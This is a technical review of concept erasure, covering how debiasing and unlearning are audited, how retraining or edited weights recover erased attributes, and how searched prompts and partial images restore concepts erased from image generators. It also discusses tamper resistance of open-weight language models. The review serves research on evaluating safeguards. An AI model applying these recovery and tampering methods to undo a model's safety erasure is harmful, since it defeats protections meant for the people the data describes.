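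For example, suppose the encoder outputs (t, g), where t is a task signal unrelated to gender and g is 1 for women and −1 for men. The eraser sets the second coordinate to zero. If training changes the encoder's output to (t + g, g), the eraser returns (t + g, 0), and the first coordinate's means for women and men differ by 2. This can happen without the developer intending it. When gender helps to predict profession, ordinary training to predict profession favours an encoder that puts gender in the coordinate the eraser doesn't change.

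*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for refitting LEACE every five epochs while the encoder trains. One system in the paper transmits vectors computed from face photographs so that a receiver can tell whether the person is smiling, and is designed to hide the person's gender. An attacker trained on the erased vectors predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from the smile label alone.

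These figures are weak evidence that refitting blocks the detour. The same system with no privacy mechanism scored only about 2 points higher, so it was also below 58.0%. An attacker who saw only the smile predictions reached 57.4%. The receiver computes those predictions from the erased vectors, so a well-trained attacker with the vectors should do at least as well.

Full independence does not protect against someone who can train the encoder. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* with a one-weight model. Let the input s represent gender as 1 or −1, and let the encoder output a·s. With a = 0, every vector is zero and reveals nothing about gender. If the developer trains the output to equal s under squared loss, the loss is ½(a − 1)² and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 sets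 a to 1, and the output then gives gender exactly.

In a variant, the output is a·b·s. This is zero for everyone both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when a and b are both 0, so no probe on the vectors can distinguish the two models. Gradient descent recovers gender in one step from the first setting but never from the second, because the gradients for a and b are both zero there.

Training recovers the erased concept in these examples because the encoder still receives the original input. An eraser removes gender from a vector but not from the biography, so a developer with labelled biographies can always try to teach the network to compute gender again. An auditor can measure how much data and training this takes, and whether gender is easier to teach to the erased network than to one that never encoded it.

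### Removable erasers and edited weights

If the eraser is a separate component, the developer can delete it and recover X without training. *PEFTDebias* (2023) stores its debiasing in a small set of extra parameters and keeps them frozen while the rest of a language model trains on a new task. Freezing is meant to preserve the debiasing during ordinary use, but someone who has the model can remove those parameters.

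Merging the eraser into the weights hides it without changing this. If the next layer computes Vh(x) + b, and h(x) = Mx + c, the owner can replace that layer with

(VM)x + (Vc + b)

The released file then contains no visible eraser, and the outputs are the same as before. But the previous layer still produces X, and anyone who runs the model can read gender there. A passing probe result on h(X) is therefore weak evidence of what the whole model still computes.

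How much of a concept survives in edited weights depends partly on which weights the owner allowed to change. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reporting one feature. In 100 networks with a fixed encoder, the output's AUROC for that feature fell to 0.505, but restoring one bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815. In a set of 30 networks, the same repair gave an AUROC of 0.820 with a fixed encoder and 0.501 with an encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder. More flexible predictors still found traces of the feature.

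Recovering an erased concept by changing the weights matters less when the original model is public. Someone who wants to predict gender from biographies can run unmodified BERT, so recovering gender from an erased copy adds little to what they can already do. Recovery is a larger concern when the owner releases only the erased model, or when an honest developer accidentally restores the concept.

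### Telling recovery from new learning

A developer with enough labelled biographies can train almost any capable network to predict gender. A high score after retraining is therefore evidence of incomplete erasure only if the network could not have learned to predict gender from the retraining alone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test around this problem for unlearning, which tries to remove facts from a trained language model. They count a fact as removed only if the weights have zero mutual information with it. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

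Researchers split a set of unrelated facts into five parts of 157 facts each, made a model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the years of some events doesn't reveal the years of others, so correct answers on the fifth part should come from knowledge that unlearning had hidden. They used the same learning-rate search and number of passes through the data for every method.

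Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and they tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, another disturbs its internal vectors on the unwanted topic, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

The results differed for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, so a rate near 35% may reflect little more than guessing. An auditor who tests only on recently taught information could therefore overestimate the eraser's strength.

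Deeb and Roger also built a model known to contain the answers. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden this way. They warn that the test may miss facts hidden in separate parts of a network, because undoing one edit need not undo the others.

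Dividing by the original model's accuracy, as their recovery rate does, can exaggerate recovery when a control model also scores well. An auditor can subtract the control:

recovered share = (A_erased − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

All three accuracies come from held-out cases after the same retraining. Suppose the original model scores 90% and the erased one 84%. The recovered share is 80% if the control scores 60%, but only 25% if the control scores 82%. The simple ratio is 93% in both cases.

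Counting training steps is a less reliable measure. Rosati and colleagues trained a small BERT model on a task, then scrubbed that ability from it. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to regain the ability, while a model never trained on the task needed 75 to learn it. By step count alone, scrubbing would look more effective than never training on the task. But for one scrubbed model, rewriting the weights without changing any outputs cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. A fixed budget should therefore include a search over training settings and, if the adversary can make such changes, over equivalent forms of the model.

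The score also has to include cases without the concept. Another repair that Samanta and colleagues tried on their networks made the suppressed output larger, which looked like recovery. But the output was usually even larger when the feature was absent, so the AUROC was only 0.159.

This design is difficult to extend from unrelated facts to a protected attribute such as gender, because labelled biographies of surgeons can teach a network cues that also identify women among nurses. An auditor can hold out whole professions, but some cues will still transfer, which makes the control more important.

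A control that never learned gender would need training text with no pronouns, first names or other gender cues, which is hardly possible for a useful language model. The chest X-ray case is easier, because the owner could train an encoder on images without tubes. But this would also exclude most treated collapsed lungs from the training data, so the control would differ from the original in more than one way. A randomly initialised network is a poor substitute because it lacks all the other learned features too. In the small BERT experiment, such a network had not learned the task after 1,000 steps.

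### Unlearned and filtered language models

Developers of language models can create a better control by leaving a topic out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on potentially hazardous biology, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

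They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed topic, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

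A second test is closer to what an honest developer might do. O'Brien and colleagues trained the same models on WikiText, encyclopedia articles chosen as unrelated text. The safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the removed topic did not change. Since the articles were not meant to teach that topic, the added safeguards had probably suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights. An auditor of an attribute eraser could copy this design by training the network on a task unrelated to gender and then probing the erased vectors again.

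Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtered models resist because they lack the information. They trained the published models for 293 updates and compared them before and after rewriting the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

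Rewriting closed the gap on the training questions. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. But accuracy on the training questions mostly measures new learning, and the filtered model was still 6 points behind on held-out questions, though that difference is uncertain with three runs per model. Their attack also ran for far fewer than the 10,000 steps used in the original study. The experiment is good evidence that the speed of recovery depends on more than the information in a model, but it doesn't show that filtering makes no difference under longer training.

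*TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and found that current defences added during alignment training were largely unsuccessful. It also reports that claims of resistance in earlier studies are hard to compare because the studies used different attacks, threat models and metrics.

### Further training after gender debiasing

Direct evidence on protected attributes is scarce. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) compared RoBERTa models trained to predict occupations from debiased data, then kept each model's feature extractor fixed and retrained the classifier on top. Bias returned least in the model trained on text without gender words, but it rose again in the model trained on data balanced by dropping examples. The experiment shows that a debiased classifier can be built on a biased representation.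 Because the extractor stayed fixed, it doesn't test whether an encoder can be trained to carry gender information past an eraser.

Further training doesn't always make gender more readable. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found that ordinary training on a task substantially reduced its measure of encoded gender in every model tested. The measure also fell for random baselines, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with gender. The models also hadn't undergone erasure before this training.

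*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) used the right order of steps. It first trained a model to reduce bias, then trained the encoder and a new classifier together on another task without further mitigation. One of its tasks was predicting occupations from short biographies. However, the first stage used training objectives rather than an eraser with a guarantee. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) warns that further training may undo a model's debiasing, but its experiment on this starts from an original model rather than a debiased one.

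No published study seems to have erased a protected attribute with a method such as LEACE, trained the encoder further, and compared held-out recovery of the attribute with recovery from a model that never learned it. We therefore don't know how often ordinary training makes the encoder represent an erased attribute in a way the eraser doesn't remove, or how much training that takes.

### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

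Image generators show another way edited weights can hide a concept. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Erasing a concept means stopping the model from drawing it, whether it is an object such as a church or a style such as Van Gogh's.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways to erase a concept. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when a prompt asks for it, but the model could still draw it. Destruction-based removal makes images of the concept unlikely however the model is guided.

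A test with ordinary prompts can't distinguish these, since both produce an image of something else. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to recover the concept by searching for inputs that bring it back, giving the model part of an image, and adding noise during generation so that generation covered more possibilities. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. For the fourth column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image. The last column gives accuracy on concepts that should have survived.

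| Method and what it changes | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing an image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, edits the layers that read the prompt | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x, retrains those layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE, edits those layers repeatedly | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u, retrains the image network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
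| Task vector, moves weights away from the concept | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO, trains against searched prompts | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent, makes the concept less likely | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods pass when tested with ordinary prompts. The first four mostly seem to avoid the concept rather than destroy it, because other means often bring it back. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. STEREO resists inputs found by search but not unfinished images, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

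Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew in place of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. If the guidance still points towards a concept that the model can no longer draw, the model should settle on a similar image each time. Gradient ascent and the task vector often produced a consistent replacement, while ESD-x and ESD-u produced more varied images, as expected if the edit had disrupted the guidance.

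On the project page for the conference version, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The low scores for the other methods are harder to interpret. The methods that resisted best also did worst on unrelated concepts, so some of their apparent destruction may be general damage to the model.

High scores can also mislead when the input already contains the concept. An image that is one fifth finished may show the outline of a church, and a model that never learned about churches might complete some of it. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem in one setting, where it reports that erased concepts returned in over 90% of images. The starting noise came from running the generation process backwards on a picture of the concept, and the paper acknowledges that such noise preserves information about it. Without a control model that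 never learned the concept, the figure doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the weights.

These tests leave the weights unchanged, so they measure what an edited model can still generate before anyone retrains it. Weng and colleagues also cite a study in which further training on a few samples restored erased concepts. That study would also need a control, because a model can learn the concept from the samples themselves.

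## Why published verdicts disagree

Researchers have called the same eraser both a success and a failure. An experiment by He and colleagues shows how this can happen even when the erased vectors are identical. They used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people and 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They turned the photographs into vectors with four public image networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). For each of 85 pairs of labels, they treated one label as the task and the other as the concept, then used LEACE to erase the concept.

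A linear probe trained and tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and every network. A linear attacker tested on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on which network produced the vectors. A small neural network, trained and tested on the same photographs as the linear attacker, averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

The score of 0.5 supports only the claim that the code computes LEACE correctly, since the equal-means theorem guarantees it. The scores just above 0.5 support the claim that LEACE removes most of the linear signal for new people. They may even come entirely from sampling error. If an owner fits LEACE on n examples with d dimensions, and a share p of them have the attribute, He and colleagues estimate that the leftover difference in means allows an AUROC of roughly

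Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2n · p(1 − p)) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vectors have 768 dimensions, and each fit used about 93,000 photographs. For an attribute that half of the people have, the formula gives 0.55. It assumes normally distributed groups and independent examples, so it is only a rough guide.

The neural network's scores are evidence that someone who holds the vectors can still predict the attribute well. An owner could reasonably call this erasure a success if the goal is only to keep linear classifiers from using the attribute, but not if the goal is to keep the attribute private.

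Knowing the task label made little difference here. Among people with the same label, the attackers scored between 0.860 and 0.900, about 0.003 below their ordinary scores on average. Most of the 85 pairs are only weakly associated, so the attacker can infer little from the label. The linear attacker gained more from the label. On CLIP vectors, it reached 0.579 with it, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

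### The dispute over word vectors

An early dispute about gender in word vectors also depended on who was reading the vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied vectors that the program word2vec learned from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

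Their main method, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Compute the difference between the vectors in ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and find the main direction, g, that these differences share.
2. Subtract the component along g from every gender-neutral word, such as "nurse", and rescale the result to length one.
3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

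The bias measure was the average absolute cosine between neutral words and g. For 327 occupations, it was 0.08 before debiasing. It must be zero afterwards, because the second step removes the neutral words' component along g, which is what the cosine measures.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also knew that gender can affect how neutral words relate to each other. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". To find out how much of the similarity between two words w and v came from gender, they computed

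gender share = 1 − cos(w⊥, v⊥) / (w · v)

where w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors without their components along g. The gender share for "receptionist" and "softball" was 67%. But once debiasing has removed those components, w⊥ equals w and v⊥ equals v, so the share is zero for every pair of neutral words. This measure can't detect gender information in other directions either.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender information in the rest of the vector. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their original projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors. They also tested GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one coordinate that users can drop.

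| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of splitting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of a Gaussian-kernel classifier on 4,000 words, after training on 1,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its nearest neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

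The clustering algorithm separated most of the words correctly without gender labels because debiasing leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of this leak is probably linear, as it was when *Null It Out* removed ten hand-chosen gender directions from other word vectors.

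Gonen and Goldberg measured the classifier's accuracy only on the 5,000 most gender-biased words in a vocabulary of 26,189. An attacker would probably do worse on typical words.

The measurements in the two papers are compatible. A fixed projection on g detects no gender bias in the debiased vectors, while a classifier trained on those vectors detects a lot. But the papers draw conflicting practical conclusions. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that debiased vectors "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that such methods "should not be trusted for providing gender-neutral modeling". Gonen and Goldberg have the better case, because an application would normally train its own classifier on the vectors. However, they didn't test an application, and their example of a résumé classifier that learns to prefer men from the remaining gender cues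 is hypothetical.

### The main papers compared

The table groups results by eraser. Within each group, the verdicts seem to conflict.

| Eraser and source | What the adversary sees | When it is trained | Family | Side information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues | Word vectors | Never; ten word pairs determine it | One projection | None | No bias left |
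| Hard debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg | Word vectors | After erasure | Gaussian-kernel classifier | None | 88.9% accurate |
| Adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg | Tweet vectors | Alongside the encoder | Network with one hidden layer | None | About 50% accurate |
| Adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg | Tweet vectors | After the encoder | The same kind of network | None | 56% to 63% accurate |
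| INLP, *Null It Out* | Word vectors | After erasure | Linear | None | 49.3% accurate |
| INLP, *Null It Out* | Word vectors | After erasure | Network with one hidden layer | None | 85% accurate |
| R-LACE, *Log-linear Guardedness* | Biography vectors | After erasure | Log-linear | None | At most 2% above the majority guess |
| R-LACE, *Log-linear Guardedness* | The output of a head with four to eight classes | After erasure, together with the head | Log-linear | None | Recovers almost all gender information |
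| Polynomial kernel, Ravfogel and colleagues | Word vectors | After erasure | The same kernel and settings | None | 59% accurate |
| Polynomial kernel, Ravfogel and colleagues | Word vectors | After erasure | Network with one hidden layer | None | 97% accurate |
| LEACE, the *LEACE* paper | Vectors used to fit the eraser | After erasure | Linear, with a convex loss | None | No better than a constant guess |
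| LEACE, He and colleagues | Vectors of new faces | After erasure | Neural network | None | AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 |
| LEACE, He and colleagues | Vectors of new chest X-rays | After erasure | Logistic regression or neural network | None | AUROC of 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone gives |
| LEACE, He and colleagues | Vectors of new chest X-rays | After erasure | Logistic regression or neural network | Diagnosis | AUROC of 0.771 within diagnoses, a clear leak |
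| Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues | Language-model vectors | After erasure | Three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers | None | Near chance |
| Obliviator, Avitan and colleagues | Language-model vectors | After erasure | One neural network | None | Up to 24.6 points above the majority guess |

Differences between the adversaries explain the contradictory results for every eraser except Obliviator. For adversarial training, the adversaries differ in when they learn. For INLP and the polynomial kernel, they differ in the family of functions they can use, and for hard debiasing they differ in both. In the R-LACE rows, the adversary that sees less unexpectedly recovers more, because the multiclass head supplies a nonlinear step. A neural network's success against LEACE doesn't contradict a theorem about linear classifiers. On the chest X-rays, the verdict depends on whether the audit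 gives the attacker the diagnosis.

Some studies contain both verdicts. Parikh and colleagues computed random nonlinear features of chest X-ray vectors and then applied LEACE. Linear probes scored near chance, but the patient's sex was still predictable with an AUROC between 0.831 and 0.905.

Changing the attack can also change which erasure method looks best. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski et al., 2026) compared image generators edited to stop producing nudity. Some methods resisted two attacks better than their rivals but did worse against a third.

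The choice of adversary probably doesn't explain why the two papers disagree about Obliviator. The attackers it withstood in one paper included neural networks similar to the one that defeated it in the other.

### Disagreements with other causes

Verdicts can disagree because the erasers were fitted on different data. On the chest X-rays, LEACE and TC-LEACE leaked about equally within diagnoses when He and colleagues fitted them on other patients. When both erasers were fitted on the vectors to be released, a neural network had a conditional AUROC of 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

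A paper with the first design would report a tie, and one with the second would report a clear win for TC-LEACE. Both designs are realistic. A hospital that releases a fixed archive can fit the eraser on that archive, but a hospital that will apply the eraser to future patients can't fit it on their data in advance.

Results also differ between encoders, although some apparent differences come from how the auditor picks the attacker. With the attackers that He and colleagues selected for the chest X-rays, LEACE seemed to leave much less leakage in DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP vectors than in RAD-DINO vectors. Using the neural network as the attacker for all three encoders shrinks both gaps by more than half and reverses the order of DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. On the face photographs, the encoders differed less than the two kinds of attacker did. LEACE left 91.5% of the original conditional leakage with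 MAE and 97.3% with DINOv2.

Papers can also disagree about how much an eraser damages the task. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs by 0.176, but the average loss on the face photographs was below 0.02. The main reason is that the diagnosis and the chest tube are strongly associated (β = 0.77), while the association averaged only 0.23 even in the most strongly associated third of the face pairs.

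The choice of pairs also affected the verdict on TC-LEACE. In comparisons between a person with the erased attribute and one without it, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on the most strongly associated face pairs, avoided almost none of it in the middle third, and did slightly worse than LEACE in the lowest third. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the p-values for the improvement ranged from 0.014 to 0.039. Correcting for twelve tests raised them to 0.056 to 0.109, so He and colleagues reported that the data did not support their hypothesis. A study with only strongly associated pairs would probably have reported a success.

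Fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between erasers. Akbari and colleagues sort earlier erasers by whether they edit finished vectors (INLP, SAL and KRaM) or train the language model itself (AdS). FaRM trains the model when it has task labels and otherwise edits finished vectors. Training the model changes both X and h(X) and teaches the model about the task. If professions remain more readable after AdS than after INLP, the reason may be this extra training rather than better erasure.

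How much information an eraser leaves behind depends partly on the vectors it starts with. On the biographies, even the best of Obliviator's competitors left gender easier to predict from the vectors of a fine-tuned BERT than from those of a BERT that had not been fine-tuned.

An eraser's settings can matter as much as the choice of adversary. Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations on chest X-rays with one diagnosis, edema (fluid in the lungs). After LEACE, probes predicted the patient's sex as well as they did from an ordinary network's vectors, with an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.963. Three adapters that compressed the vectors gave AUROCs from 0.554 to 0.803 for sex and about 0.833 for the diagnosis. Two papers that each tested a different one of these adapters could reach different verdicts, even if they used the same attackers. However, some of this range may be due to chance, because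 the study used only one training seed.

The same comparison included a model that gave every patient the same output. It passed the erasure test, with an AUROC of 0.502 for sex, but its AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.500. Verdicts on erasure are therefore hard to compare unless the erased vectors are about equally useful for the task.

Finally, two papers may measure different concepts or use different metrics. In Gonen and Goldberg's experiment, "gender" means the stereotype attached to a word, while in the biographies it means the pronouns used for a person. An accuracy of 70% is far above chance when the two groups are equally common, but always guessing the larger group achieves the same accuracy when that group makes up 70% of the data. An AUROC of 0.70 can't be converted into an accuracy without knowing more about the classifier's scores.

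### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To show that the adversary explains a disagreement, researchers have to change the adversary and keep the following the same:

- the original vectors, including the encoder, the layer and any fine-tuning;
- the concept and task labels, and how strongly they are associated;
- the people used to fit the eraser, train the attackers, choose between them and test them;
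- the eraser's settings and the rule for choosing them;
- the minimum task performance after erasure;
- the score and the guess it is compared with.

The CelebA experiment comes close to this. The linear attacker and the neural network were trained on the same people's erased vectors and evaluated on the same test, so the gap of more than 0.3 in AUROC between them must come from the attackers. He and colleagues note that their confidence intervals don't include variation from retraining the attackers. That variation is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but it could matter for the small differences between erasers.

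Obliviator's case needs a larger experiment, because the two papers used different sets of language models and different stopping rules, and Avitan and colleagues fitted the erasers on a small sample. Researchers could start by running all ten attackers from one paper and the neural network from the other on both papers' erased vectors.

If the neural network can predict gender from the vectors that passed the original test, the ten attackers were too weak, and the adversary explains the disagreement. If it cannot, but the ten attackers can predict gender from Avitan and colleagues' vectors, the disagreement comes from the erasure. Researchers could then refit Obliviator on the same language model in three runs, one with a larger sample, one with a looser limit on the loss of profession accuracy, and one with both. The combined run is needed because a looser limit may help only when the sample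 is large enough to estimate the dependence on gender.

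## Choosing and reporting the adversary for an audit

A controlled comparison can test the same vectors against many adversaries, but whoever approves a release needs a rule for deciding whether it passes. Researchers disagree about whether that rule should always assume the strongest adversary. Akbari and colleagues describe the goal of concept erasure as "protection against all adversaries". Ravfogel and colleagues conclude in *Log-linear Guardedness* that anyone who wants guardedness "should consider the specific adversary against which one aims to protect".

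### Whether to assume the strongest adversary

One argument for auditing against the strongest adversary is that an owner can't take vectors back after publishing them. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that retracting a public release of anonymised data is almost impossible if people later turn out to be identifiable. Attackers can also keep retraining, so published vectors will face attacks that nobody has built yet.

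Both arguments hold for vectors but not for every use of an eraser. A firm that serves only yes/no answers can stop serving them, and retraining can't give a client information that the answers don't contain.

Stopping the strongest adversary, which can use any function of the vector and the task label, is also a poor pass condition. No eraser can do this when the label is associated with the concept, so the condition doesn't help an owner choose between erasers. Akbari and colleagues tested ten attackers, which is a demanding test but covers far from all adversaries.

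Stronger erasure can reduce task accuracy. Obliviator's trade-off curves show that the size of this drop varies a lot between language models. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off depends on what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent. They are probably right about much of the drop, but some loss is unavoidable with any model when the task and the concept are associated.

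A stronger attack takes computing time and labelled examples but leaves the vectors unchanged, so any damage to them comes from the eraser. An owner can report a high attack score and still share the vectors, for example because the recipient has signed a contract.

Ravfogel and colleagues advised considering the specific adversary after showing that a multiclass classifier can recover a concept that a linear probe misses. In their case, doing so made the test stricter, so their advice isn't an argument for weaker tests either.

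### What perfect erasure costs

Another objection to aiming for the strongest adversary is that perfect erasure may leave nothing useful. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show that this isn't true in general. They assume a finite set of possible vectors, with more vectors than concept values. They also assume that no vector occurs in two groups, so the original vector determines a person's gender. An eraser can then make h(X) fully independent of gender and still keep information about X, up to a limit:

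I(h(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z)

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a person's vector once their gender is known. The bound holds because the eraser takes only X as input, so the information h(X) gives about X equals the information it gives about gender, which is zero, plus the information it adds about X when gender is already known, which can't exceed H(X | Z).

Since the vector determines gender, H(X | Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). With equal numbers of women and men, H(Z) is one bit, so the bound requires a loss of only one bit. An eraser that keeps more than H(X | Z) leaks at least the excess. If the vectors contain 20 bits and the eraser keeps 19.5, it leaks at least half a bit about gender.

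But the bound counts all information about the vector, whether or not it helps with the task. Suppose half of all applicants are women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Each combination of gender and profession has its own vector. The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues pairs vectors that are equally common in their groups:

| Applicants | Share | Erased vector |
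|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | a |
| Male surgeons | 40% | a |
| Female surgeons | 10% | b |
| Male nurses | 10% | b |

Women and men both receive the erased vector *a* 80% of the time, so the erased vector is independent of gender. It also keeps 0.72 bits, the most that the bound allows. But half of the people with each erased vector are nurses, as in the whole population, so the vector gives no information about profession. Worse, anyone who knows an applicant's profession can combine it with the erased vector to determine the applicant's gender exactly.

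An eraser that keeps less information overall can be more useful. For example, it could output "nurse" or "surgeon" and randomly relabel enough female nurses and male surgeons that half of each gender gets "nurse". The output would then be right for 70% of applicants, the highest possible accuracy for any output independent of gender.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add that no eraser can reach the bound if the groups' distributions don't match in this way, but that holds only for deterministic erasers. Suppose women have two possible vectors with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and men have two others with probabilities of 50% each. A random eraser can give both groups the outputs a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It sends the women's first vector to a or b and their second to c. It sends the men's first vector to a and their second to b or c. Someone who knows the gender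 can recover the original vector from the output, so this eraser reaches the bound.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used synthetic points to compare erasers with the bound. Their own method reached the bound when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM erased the concept but squeezed the points into a small region.

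On GloVe vectors and vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, their method leaked less than its competitors and kept about as much information as the other nonlinear erasers. However, it requires knowing the distribution of each group's vectors, which they could only estimate. They also estimated the leakage with a classifier, so the results don't establish full independence on real data.

Perfect erasure can therefore, in principle, leave a useful vector when the concept is unrelated to the task. When the two are associated, perfect erasure makes the vector less useful, and the strength of the association determines the minimum loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that fair outcomes don't require complete erasure, so an owner whose only goal is fairness may have no reason to accept that loss.

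### Standards from security and data protection

Security researchers often test a defence with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it. An adaptive attack on an eraser must do more than retrain a standard classifier. LEACE equalises only the group means, so an adaptive attacker would add squares and products of the coordinates as features. The attacker would try other kernel widths against an eraser that uses a kernel, and non-neural classifiers against one guided by neural probes.

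By this standard, the attackers that He and colleagues used were only partly adaptive. These attackers trained on erased vectors, but their neural network had the same configuration for every eraser. An attack tailored to LEACE might therefore do better than the reported results.

Data protection law focuses more on realistic attacks. Under Recital 26 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, whether a person is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The ICO advises that organisations don't have to consider purely hypothetical risks.

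The ICO applies this through a "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet and public records, and may question people who know more. Examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies. For valuable data, the ICO also expects organisations to consider intruders with specialist equipment or a willingness to break the law. This guidance is under review because UK law changed in 2025.

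The result can depend on who holds the data, as the EU's highest court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued the case under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which contain the same "reasonably likely" test.

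According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the code may stop a recipient from identifying the people who commented. But the SRB also had a duty to tell these people who would receive their comments. That duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could. The same comments can therefore need a separate assessment for each legal question.

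A test of what is reasonable leaves room for convenient assumptions. *Between nuance and caution*, a commentary on the ruling, warns against reducing it to subjective judgements that ignore established de-identification methods. An auditor who rules out an attacker as unlikely should therefore record why.

These legal tests concern whether a person can be identified, while an eraser is meant to prevent someone from inferring an attribute. A partner who receives vectors with names attached can easily identify each person but may still be unable to infer a hidden attribute. Conversely, a vector that reveals nothing about gender may still be unique to one person.

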